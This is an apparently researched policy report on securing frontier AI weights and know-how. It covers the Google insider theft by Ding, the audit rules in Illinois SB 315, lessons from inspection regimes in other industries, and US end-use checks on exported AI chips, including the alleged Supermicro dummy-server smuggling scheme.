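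The uploads are the most promising place to look in this case, but a small random sample would almost certainly have missed Ding's. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, or roughly two billion over the 346 days. If each of the 1,255 documents was one event, a random sample of 10,000 events would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of them.

A member of Google's security team testified that Ding's copies had lost the markings, such as authors' names, that the company's filter relied on. Counting each person's uploads would have worked much better, because a count doesn't depend on markings and Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day alone. It would also have flagged employees who were saving their holiday photos, so somebody would have had to review the results.

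The easiest improvement would have been to search Ding's full history on 8 December, when the investigator already had his name and a suspicious upload. Google ran that search three weeks later and found the other uploads. An earlier search would have shown Google that it could not rely on his signed statement, and might have prevented the download to his own computer. A web search could also have exposed him before the interview, because the organisers of the Beijing event had published a profile of Ding and his company on 25 November.

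Google could also have cut off all of Ding's access at once. It suspended his network account about an hour after the tip, but the next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from his work laptop before Google locked it. The deletion achieved little, since the FBI later found the copies in his cloud account. An auditor could measure how quickly a company cuts off access by having it dismiss a fictitious employee and recording when that employee loses access to each account, device and door.

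### Why a valid permission is the hardest case

Access controls check whether an account may open a file, and they correctly allowed Ding to open the documents he took. He had also kept notes about his work since his first day at Google, so copying text from internal documents was normal for him. His purpose and what he did with the copies afterwards made the copying theft, and a permission list does not record either of those things.

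Monitoring can look for unusual behaviour instead, but honest people greatly outnumber thieves. Suppose 160,000 people can open a set of documents and ten of them are stealing. A program that flags 90% of the thieves and only 1% of everyone else will flag nine thieves and about 1,600 honest employees. Investigators who have to clear nearly 180 innocent people for every thief will get used to accepting the explanations people give them.

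Something like this may have happened at Google in December 2023, when a genuine alarm led to the right man and he gave an innocent explanation. An outsider could not have done the same, because merely being in the network would prove a break-in.

Few people need a copy of a model's weights, so a company can avoid much of the insider problem by limiting access, and an auditor can ask why anyone has permission at all. That question is less useful for design documents, because the people working on the chips need them. Google could have cut the number of people with access from 160,000 to the few hundred who worked on the chips. That would have been a large improvement, but Ding was one of those few hundred and would have kept his access. A second approver would have approved him for the same reason.

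Under its 2025 standard, Anthropic doesn't promise to stop insiders who have access to the weights, so the standard wouldn't cover an employee with that access, even one who stole as clumsily as Ding did.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

An auditor who examined only how Google protected Gemini's weights could have given the company the highest rating throughout those nineteen months. Ding took the files out through an ordinary work laptop, and they were small. Even at a generous megabyte per page, 14,000 pages would take about 31 hours to send under an outbound limit of one megabit per second, whereas two terabytes of weights would take half a year.

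RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights (Brass-Gershovich et al.) covers this kind of loss. It treats the know-how behind AI models as a separate target from the weights, with five security levels and 44 attack vectors, compared with 38 for weights. Treating them separately makes sense because a competitor who learns how to train a model more cheaply can build one without access to the original weights.

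Know-how is also much harder to audit than weights. A company can at least try to list every copy of its weights, but know-how is spread across design documents, code, chat messages and meetings, and some of it is only in people's memories. A new training method that fits on one page of about 3,000 characters takes less than half a second to send even at 64 kilobits per second, which is the strictest limit on outgoing data that anyone is likely to accept to protect weights. An employee could also explain the method over the phone without using the company's network.

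Ding seems to have understood the difference between confidential documents and what an employee knows. In August 2022, while he still worked for Google, Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell the staff about Google's internal library and asked whether any of it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, "but knowledge is not", once a person has left the job. He was partly right, because people are generally free to take their skills to a new employer, and the boundary between a skill and a secret is often unclear.

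An auditor can check whether chip engineers have access to notes on training methods that their jobs don't require, whether employees declare outside work, and whether anyone verifies what they declare. These checks should cover everyone in a sensitive role, whatever their nationality. The US government's China Initiative produced a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin, and rights groups criticised it before the Biden administration ended it in 2022.

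All of this is weaker evidence than a login test in which the system correctly refuses access. The auditor can confirm that twelve people attended a meeting about a new method, but can't test whether one of them later described it to a friend.

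## Audits required by law, and the record of older inspection regimes

Google hired its own auditors, and Anthropic decides which of its controls outsiders may examine. From 2028, Illinois will partly limit this discretion by requiring the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year. But each company will write most of the rules its auditor checks it against, and older industries that replaced self-assessment with audits have had mixed results.

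### What Illinois requires from 2028

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Lawmakers based much of it on laws in California and New York, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenue of $400 million therefore needs no audit, even if its weights would be just as useful to a thief as a larger company's.

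From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, from testing for dangerous capabilities to internal governance. One is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. Every year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with this whole part of the Act.

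The developer must give the auditor all the materials the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may forbid the auditor to take notes or copies, and may require all reading to be done on its premises. The Act gives the auditor no explicit right to enter a data centre, open a server or try to break in, so the visit could take place entirely in a meeting room. The Act's duties fall on the developer, so a cloud company that rents out the machines doesn't have to let the auditor in.

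The auditor states in the report whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls in detail, and describes the methods and information used. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still black out trade secrets and details of its cybersecurity, so the state may never see the parts about how well the weights are protected.

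A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. $1 million is about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company the Act covers.

The Act requires a company to hire an auditor every year from January 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

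### Checking a company against its own promises

Under the Illinois Act, an auditor must check whether the company follows its framework, but not whether the framework would prevent theft of the weights. The Act doesn't specify how secure the weights must be, what type of attacker they must be protected against, or what test the protection must pass.

Suppose two companies protect their weights in the same way. At both, ordinary staff need a colleague's approval for access, but a dozen administrators can exempt themselves. One company promises in its framework that nobody can reach the weights alone, while the other promises "appropriate access controls". The auditor would have to report a deviation at the first company but could pass the second, even though their security is the same. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little. A company must publish a justification if it weakens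 its framework, but it doesn't have to justify writing a vague one in the first place.

The same problem would arise with a precise but narrow promise, such as Anthropic's 2025 standard, which leaves out insiders with access to the weights.

The required assessment of internal controls gives a determined auditor more scope, because the auditor could reasonably argue that assessing an access control in detail means trying to get past it. But the Act calls for experience with experts in the "safety of frontier models" and doesn't mention security. A firm that specialises in testing whether models help people build weapons might qualify without employing anyone who can trace who has access to a file.

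Two gaps in the Act's definitions also weaken the protection of weights. First, the Act doesn't define "unreleased". The natural reading is that weights remain unreleased until the company publishes them, even if millions of customers already use the model, but a company could try to argue that a model on sale has been released. The state should settle this before 2028. Second, companies must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service stole all of a company's weights, this clause would not require the company to report the theft until somebody was hurt as a result.

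The audit would still be an improvement on a blog post, because an outsider with access to unredacted documents would check the company's claims every year, and the company would risk a penalty for a materially false statement about its compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. That description is fair, although the company chooses what the auditor verifies.

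### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and its wording is nearly the same as the Illinois Act's. New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that together they amount to a national standard. For the security of weights, however, this standard mainly requires companies to have a policy and follow it.

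The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers security in more detail, with a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Each company that signs it specifies a "Security Goal", defined by the attackers it intends to stop, and chooses measures to meet that goal. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), these measures include preventing unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased model parameters (weights) and guarding against insiders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists background checks for people with access to unreleased weights, independent external security reviews, and red-teaming, in which hired attackers test the defences. The Code also covers physical infrastructure, which the Illinois Act doesn't mention.

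CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, and companies may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, demand access to models and order recalls.

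The EU and Illinois rules could complement each other, because the Code describes good security in more detail and the Illinois Act more firmly requires a yearly outside audit. A developer that copied its commitments under the Code into its Illinois framework would give its auditor something definite to check. The Act slightly encourages this by requiring the framework to describe how the company incorporates international standards and industry best practices, but no rule requires the company to choose demanding ones.

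### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Two auditors could both write "substantially complied" after doing very different amounts of work. AVERI, the non-profit that took part in the sealed test of Gemini, has proposed four levels to show how much a reader should trust an auditor's conclusion. These levels are separate from RAND's security levels, which describe how well a company protects its weights, so a level 4 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's security is very poor.

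| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor would probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, some internal documents, signed statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything hidden on purpose |
| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Models without their safeguards, extensive internal documents, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
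| 3: high | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, and hardware altered by a supplier |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample chips and short-notice visits to buildings | Methods that even well-funded designers of the checks don't know |

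AVERI recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At level 1 the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. At level 2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and should notice when a basic security control doesn't work, for example when a former employee's account can still open the weights.

Most of the hardware checks in earlier sections appear only at level 4, which AVERI considered infeasible when it proposed the scale. That seems a little too pessimistic for some of these checks. An inspector can already arrive at short notice and count the optical fibres, even though nobody can yet verify every chip in a large data centre. A company that wants only a level 2 audit of its paperwork could still agree to an unannounced visit.

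The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level. An auditor with unredacted documents and a few months could probably get close to level 2, while one who spends three weeks reading in a meeting room would be at level 1. The auditor has to describe the methods, so readers should be able to tell the difference unless the company redacts that part.

### What audits found in other industries

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared what they describe as seven US regimes for enforcing security standards in industries such as health care, defence, electricity and nuclear power. They found that companies are less likely to comply fully without independent checks.

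US law requires hospitals, insurers and other health-care organisations to protect patients' electronic records. At first the government relied mainly on the organisations' self-assessments, and usually conducted formal audits only after a complaint or a reported breach. When officials started auditing a sample unprompted, they found widespread non-compliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards.

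The US Department of Defense also let defence contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample and found contractors without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Some also managed software flaws poorly and failed to protect sensitive government information. Many contractors now need an outside assessment before they can win a contract. This case is especially relevant to AI because RAND's SL3 benchmark for securing model weights includes rules for protecting the same category of information. An AI company that says it meets SL3 when nobody has checked is making much the same kind of claim as those contractors did.

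Outside checks can also fail, as they have in the payment-card industry. Businesses that handle card data can use approved scanning services, which probe their systems for known weaknesses. Independent researchers tested the scanners and found that some didn't consistently detect publicly known flaws, so some businesses received certificates while serious weaknesses remained. The same kind of test would work well for AI auditors. A regulator could set up a server with a dummy file of weights and ten deliberate mistakes, such as an unprotected backup, and ask each would-be auditor to find them. It should reject any auditor who misses most of them.

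The US health department had 30% fewer investigators for health records in 2023 than in 2010, and just 60 at one point, although complaints and incidents had risen considerably. The rules on health records cover more than a million organisations, so 60 investigators each examining one a week would need over 300 years to examine them all. The department's inspector general also concluded in 2024 that the audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected the records. In cloud computing, the government was so slow to authorise new providers that some agencies used unauthorised services instead.

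AI has far fewer companies to audit, so a team of 60 could spend months at each one, but people with the right skills would be scarce. AVERI estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI. There are many more ordinary security auditors, but few have experience protecting model weights.

Rules can also become outdated while everyone complies with them. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2020 review of the programme for high-risk chemical plants, which found that the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023, so the standards are no longer enforceable.

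This record supports independent checks, but it doesn't show how many thefts or attacks they prevented. Mitch and colleagues warn that little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies actually were, so they could compare mostly compliance and couldn't say which approach gives the best security. The contractors' lack of multifactor authentication, a basic defence they had promised to have, is a good reason to distrust self-assessment. Measuring how much the audits helped would require different evidence, such as break-in rates before and after the change.

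### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Nuclear power comes closest to testing directly whether security stops an attack. In a force-on-force exercise, mock attackers try to reach and "destroy" a set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor, while the plant's guards try to stop them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, runs the exercises.

In the 1990s, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the nuclear plants they tested, even though the operators knew the date well in advance. The tests were also easier to defend against than a real attack. In 2003 Congress's audit office criticised exercises in which plants had added guards or barriers beforehand and the attackers carried rubber guns. Each plant held an exercise only about once every eight years. Since 2005 the law has required one at least every three years, and the attackers now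 succeed only occasionally. That probably reflects better defences, though changes to the exercises can also affect the results.

An exercise like this can reveal problems that an inspection of documents would miss, such as a guard taking the wrong staircase. A version for AI would give an attack team a target, such as a dummy file stored next to the real weights, and some of the capabilities of the attackers the company says it can stop. It would test whether the guards, the alarms and the outbound limit work together. The company's staff shouldn't know the date, but a few people need to, because armed guards might otherwise mistake the testers for real intruders.

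People would notice if attackers blew up a pump at a nuclear plant, but attackers can steal a model's weights from a data centre undetected. The attack team should therefore wait before reporting its success, so that the exercise also measures how long the company takes to notice a theft by itself.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois Act, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant corruption, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

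AVERI argues that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. It also cites a more extreme case, in which the aviation regulator let Boeing employees act on the regulator's behalf. Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX aircraft, and 39% of employees in an internal survey reported undue pressure from management. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An outside firm is more independent than an employee, but it can face a weaker form of the same pressure. Self-accreditation under the SL5 Standard also has this problem.

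The case for letting a company choose its own auditor is that the auditor learns where the company's defences are weak, so the company needs to trust it. Few firms are qualified, and a state agency may not know which ones are good.

The state could maintain a list of firms that have passed a practical test, assign one to each developer, and replace it after a few years. The developer could reject a firm for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, but could not choose its own. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering the Act, so it could easily collect the auditors' fees in the same way and pay the auditors itself. It would be harder to hire a few officials who can judge an auditor's work, and the health-care case shows the risk of trying to do this cheaply.

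### Fixed rules or stated outcomes

A regulator can prescribe a measure, such as a physical security key for every login, or an outcome, such as "no criminal gang can copy the weights". Supporters of prescribed measures value their clarity, because the company knows what to buy, the auditor knows what to check, and two auditors should reach the same answer. Critics respond that companies then tick boxes and stop thinking. Several people whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed complained that prescribed measures don't fit the variety of real sites. A fence, for example, makes sense around a chemical plant but not around a university laboratory in the middle of an open campus.

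Rules that specify an outcome let companies adopt better methods, which matters in a field where the chips change every year or two. But an auditor can't observe that no gang could succeed in an attack, and has to judge whether the company's plan is good enough. That judgment takes skill and can be disputed, and a company can use the flexibility to underinvest in security.

Mitch and colleagues sketch a mandatory AI regime that combines fixed controls with a required outcome. Every covered company would have to meet a baseline of controls, roughly at RAND's SL3. Companies with the most powerful models would also have to stop sophisticated state attackers from reaching the weights, by whatever methods work. Inspectors would visit sites, and government teams would attack some companies' systems to test their defences. The regulator could halt training after repeated or severe failures.

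For weights, a good compromise might be to specify a test and let the company choose how to pass it. A rule could give a tester an ordinary engineer's account for two weeks, and the company would pass only if the tester could not read even the first kilobyte of the weights. The company could use permissions, isolated networks or a method not yet invented, and two auditors should still agree on whether it passed. The rule would become outdated more slowly than a list of required products, but the tester's tools would have to keep up with those of real attackers.

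### What audits cost

According to Mitch and colleagues, many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, report that the security rules for defence work are a barrier to entry. They often have no security team, and they have to pay for upgrades, assessments and training every year. If AI regulation had the same effect, it could protect the largest developers from competition. Strict rules could also slow American companies while their Chinese competitors don't have to follow them.

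The Illinois audit should be cheap by comparison. AVERI very roughly estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue, and smaller companies are exempt. If Congress passes an equivalent federal law and Illinois accepts it, the Act lets a company comply through that law, so the company would avoid paying for the same audit twice.

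The security measures an audit might demand are far more expensive than the audit itself. A tight limit on outbound data slows research every day, and shielding a building costs a lot before anyone has trained a model in it. The objection about competition with China is therefore reasonable for something like SL5, but weak for an audit that checks whether a company keeps its existing promises. Competition is also a reason for better security, since a company that saves money on security may lose its weights to the competitor it was trying to beat. The revenue threshold is harder to defend because it spares small companies the cost but leaves them as targets for thieves. A lighter check for smaller developers of frontier models would probably be worth having.

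### Is once a year often enough?

The Illinois Act requires an audit every year. If an auditor needs three months to write up the findings and the company takes the full 30 days allowed to publish them, the evidence in the latest public report will be between four and sixteen months old. Evidence of that age is acceptable for a concrete wall, but much less so for defences against hackers, whose tools are improving quickly.

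Suppose an auditor tests a company's network in March against the best AI attackers of the time and finds it safe. In September a developer releases a much stronger model, which can break into similar networks without human help.

The March result is then poor evidence about the company's safety, but under a yearly cycle the next test is still six months away. The company may still follow every procedure in its framework, even though the framework's assumptions about attackers are out of date.

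If a model broke into a simulated network in a laboratory, the auditor could no longer vouch for the company's network without a new test. The result wouldn't prove that the model could steal the company's weights, because a simulated network may have no defenders. Staff at a real company can notice an intruder and disconnect a machine, and the model would still have to get the weights past any limit on outbound data.

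RAND's attacker classes have the same weakness, because they pair a very small budget with little expertise. If a strong hacking model became available without safeguards, for instance because someone stole its weights, an amateur could use skills far beyond their own. An auditor could then no longer infer an attacker's skill from their budget.

Audits should check different things at different intervals, as AVERI also recommends. An auditor could inspect the building once a year and after any construction work, while automated tests could try the access controls every hour. The arrival of a much stronger hacking model, from any developer, should trigger a new attack test within weeks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) partly supports this approach, because its signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their measures work. The Illinois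 Act requires a company to describe what would trigger an update of its framework, so a company could voluntarily list the arrival of such a model as a trigger.

AI could also make the extra tests affordable. If each run cost $1,000, a weekly attack by the newest model would cost $52,000 a year, well below AVERI's estimate for even a level 1 audit. The company should run these tests on an isolated copy of its network, since a model that is good at breaking in may also attack systems outside the test. The auditor would then have to confirm that the copy matches the real network, including forgotten machines such as old backup servers.

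## Inspecting exported chips: US end-use checks

The US government sends officials abroad to check whether buyers of exported AI chips still have them. These visits, called end-use checks, help enforce export controls. With AI chips, the main worry is that someone has passed them on to China. According to US prosecutors, smugglers prepared for one such visit in December 2025 by putting serial number stickers on fake servers.

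### Who visits, and with whose permission

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs end-use checks. Before a shipment, it may check whether the buyer is genuine. After delivery, it may carry out a post-shipment verification, which is the more useful check against smuggling. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), compliance specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments for these verifications. An export control officer then visits the buyer to confirm that all the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as intended.

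The specialists propose one of three ratings, and a supervisor approves it. "Favorable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, for example because the buyer refused entry or nobody could find the goods. This is clearer than NIST's scheme, in which "other than satisfied" covers both a fault and a lack of evidence.

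US officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the buyer to let them in and the host government to tolerate the visit. In China, the commerce ministry has traditionally arranged the visits and sent its own staff along, which practically rules out surprise inspections. The US does have leverage over future trade, because it can put an uncooperative buyer on a watch list so that its next licence application gets more scrutiny.

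The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers stationed at embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. According to H.R. 4505, a House bill on end-use checks (text on congress.wiki), there were only 11 such officers abroad as of 2025. Each would have averaged almost 150 checks a year, often in several countries. The total covers goods ranging from firearms to aircraft parts, and BIS gives no separate figure for AI chips.

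The inspector general counted 174 end-use checks on exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, down from 238 in 2023 but well above the 62 in 2022. The 2024 figure is about one check per 10,000 exports. Most exports are harmless, so this ratio doesn't show how many risky shipments went unchecked.

BIS's follow-up after choosing a shipment is more worrying. Of 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in the database. Nobody had carried out 23 of these. Officers had done most of the other 76, but the specialists hadn't rated them and sent them to a supervisor, and half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with bad results, the specialists hadn't added the Chinese parties to the watch list. BIS's managers learned all this from the auditors, because the database can't send reminders.

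The 23 missed shipments were worth $1.75 million in total, roughly the price of six AI servers, so they don't account for the billions of dollars' worth of chips that disappeared. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations. It had already asked for about twice as much money for its defence-related work, some of it for overseas enforcement, in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

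### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian company that builds AI servers. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it.

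Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's guilty plea doesn't confirm every detail of the indictment, so the account below still consists of allegations.

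The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

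Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says they put shipments on hold and started audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it seem that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

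For an audit by Supermicro in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly put dummy servers in a warehouse Company-1 had rented. The real servers had already gone to China. The Justice Department describes the dummies as non-working physical replicas and says the defendants staged thousands of them in all. According to the broadcaster KION, the indictment says that one auditor didn't look at the dummies in person. Sun supplied photos and videos while the auditor was elsewhere enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

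The Commerce Department carried out its own inspection in December. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and packed the dummies into Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. The Justice Department calls this an "attempt" to pass the inspection and doesn't say whether the officer was deceived.

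If the allegations are true, the people being inspected designed the scheme to satisfy inspectors who relied on boxes, stickers, leases and the customer's word. The fake leases and the friendly auditor show that they had anticipated each of these checks. Stickers are particularly weak evidence, because anyone can remove one with a hair dryer and put it on another machine.

The warehouse should also have raised suspicion, because AI servers lose value quickly and a real cloud company would want to plug them in as soon as possible. If a server with eight accelerators costs about $300,000 and draws ten kilowatts, $510 million buys 1,700 servers, which need 17 megawatts before cooling. A customer would find it much harder to forge a year of electricity use than a lease if the inspector asks the power company directly.

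### Checks that would have exposed a dummy

The Commerce officer could have made the check more thorough in several ways. The last column of the table covers the case where the smugglers knew about the check in advance.

| Check | Likely result with a dummy | How smugglers could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the sticker | Looks fine | Move a sticker |
| Switch the server on | It doesn't start | Hide a cheap working computer inside |
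| Send the accelerators a signed challenge | No valid answer | Borrow genuine servers for the day |
| Come back unannounced | The smugglers have no time to prepare | Keep good dummies there permanently |

The signed challenge is the strongest of these methods for telling a real accelerator from a fake one. The inspector picks a box, has someone plug in the server without connecting it to any network, and uses a laptop to request a signed attestation from each accelerator. A replica can't produce one because it has no signing key. The inspector must also check each chip's identity against this customer's purchase record, because the customer could otherwise present someone else's chips.

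The inspector would need to test only a few servers. If nine in ten are dummies, two random picks have a 99% chance of including at least one, by the same sampling calculation used for altered chips. If the warehouse doesn't have suitable power, the inspector could choose two boxes and go with them to the nearest data centre. This might take an afternoon, which is a lot of time for an officer with three checks a week but a small burden for a customer with $2.5 billion worth of servers.

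A surprise visit would probably also have exposed the deception, even if the officer had only read the serial numbers on the stickers. Sun relabelled the dummies in December, so they probably did not have the right numbers before then. An officer who arrived in October might therefore have found hundreds of servers with the wrong serial numbers, or no servers at all.

The two checks also cover each other's weaknesses. Smugglers who expect a challenge could keep a hundred genuine servers and truck them to whichever warehouse is inspected next. A second visit a week later would make that expensive. But surprise visits need the host government's permission, which is one reason for the interest in checking chips remotely.

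### Measuring distance with a delay

In location verification, a server in a known place sends an accelerator a random number over the internet, and the accelerator signs it and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, and they have to go there and back. The chip can therefore be no further away than

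distance = speed × round-trip time / 2

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres from the server. A circle of that radius around a server in Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta but no part of mainland China or Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

Smugglers could not pass the check by leaving a small computer in Singapore to forward the challenge to the real chip in Shenzhen, because only the chip can sign, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away. The round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds in fibre. Radio signals are faster, travelling through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, so a careful verifier would assume that speed and conclude that a chip answering within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. China is farther than that from Singapore.

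The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because a laptop in Singapore could then sign on behalf of a chip located anywhere. Physical attacks on enclaves in 2025 yielded keys for forging attestations, so the chip's key may be vulnerable too.

Delay gives only a maximum distance between a chip and a server, because an overloaded router, a detour in the cable or the time taken to compute the signature can make the chip look farther away than it is. Five milliseconds of computing adds 500 kilometres to that maximum. An honest buyer's chip in Jakarta, on a poor connection, might take 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The check would then show only that the chip is within 4,000 kilometres of Singapore, an area that includes much of China. Somebody has to follow up such a result, as with the "unverified" rating.

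Timing a chip's reply to verify its location is nearly useless near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so even a verification server in Hanoi would have to receive the reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that the chip was not in China. Few connections are fast enough once the time the chip takes to sign its reply is included. A site visit would work better there.

A chip also has to be running and online to respond. Dummies in a warehouse would never respond, but neither would genuine servers in storage or in a data centre that has no outside connections for security reasons. The rules would therefore have to treat months of failure to respond as a reason to visit. Such a rule would have flagged half a billion dollars' worth of Company-1's servers by the summer of 2025, without anyone having to judge whether a server looked genuine.

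### What Nvidia can do already

Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence, software that data-centre operators can use to monitor their accelerators. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, and that customers would choose whether to install it. The location software could help an honest operator find missing equipment, but a smuggler would not install it. Voluntary software therefore does little against smuggling unless there are consequences when a chip fails to respond.

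In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed rules for compulsory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm it. The claim therefore rests on the word of Foster, who wants the rules to become law.

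Measuring one chip's delay is easy, but following up on failed checks across a whole fleet is not. If a million exported accelerators had to check in every month and 1% failed for innocent reasons, BIS would have 10,000 cases a month to resolve. Its officers completed fewer than 2,000 checks of all kinds in a year. Most of the follow-up would have to be automatic, with visits only for large groups of chips that still don't check in.

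### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro charges became public. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the case had given the bill new urgency.

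*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. Periodic on-site audits or signals from the chip would count, and Newsroom America also lists signed statements from companies. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, so the bill doesn't necessarily require location verification by delay. It could lead to a signed challenge for every chip or to more of the kind of paperwork that Company-1 allegedly forged.

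Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random, and that people who know when inspectors are coming can move equipment. The Supermicro allegations support this. The text doesn't forbid surprise visits, though, so the Commerce Department could fix the problem in its rules.

By December the Act had become one of three chip measures attached to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December 2026 and that the House could vote on it that week. The bill would set new requirements for businesses to track their chips, give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and push allies to sell China less chipmaking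 equipment. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

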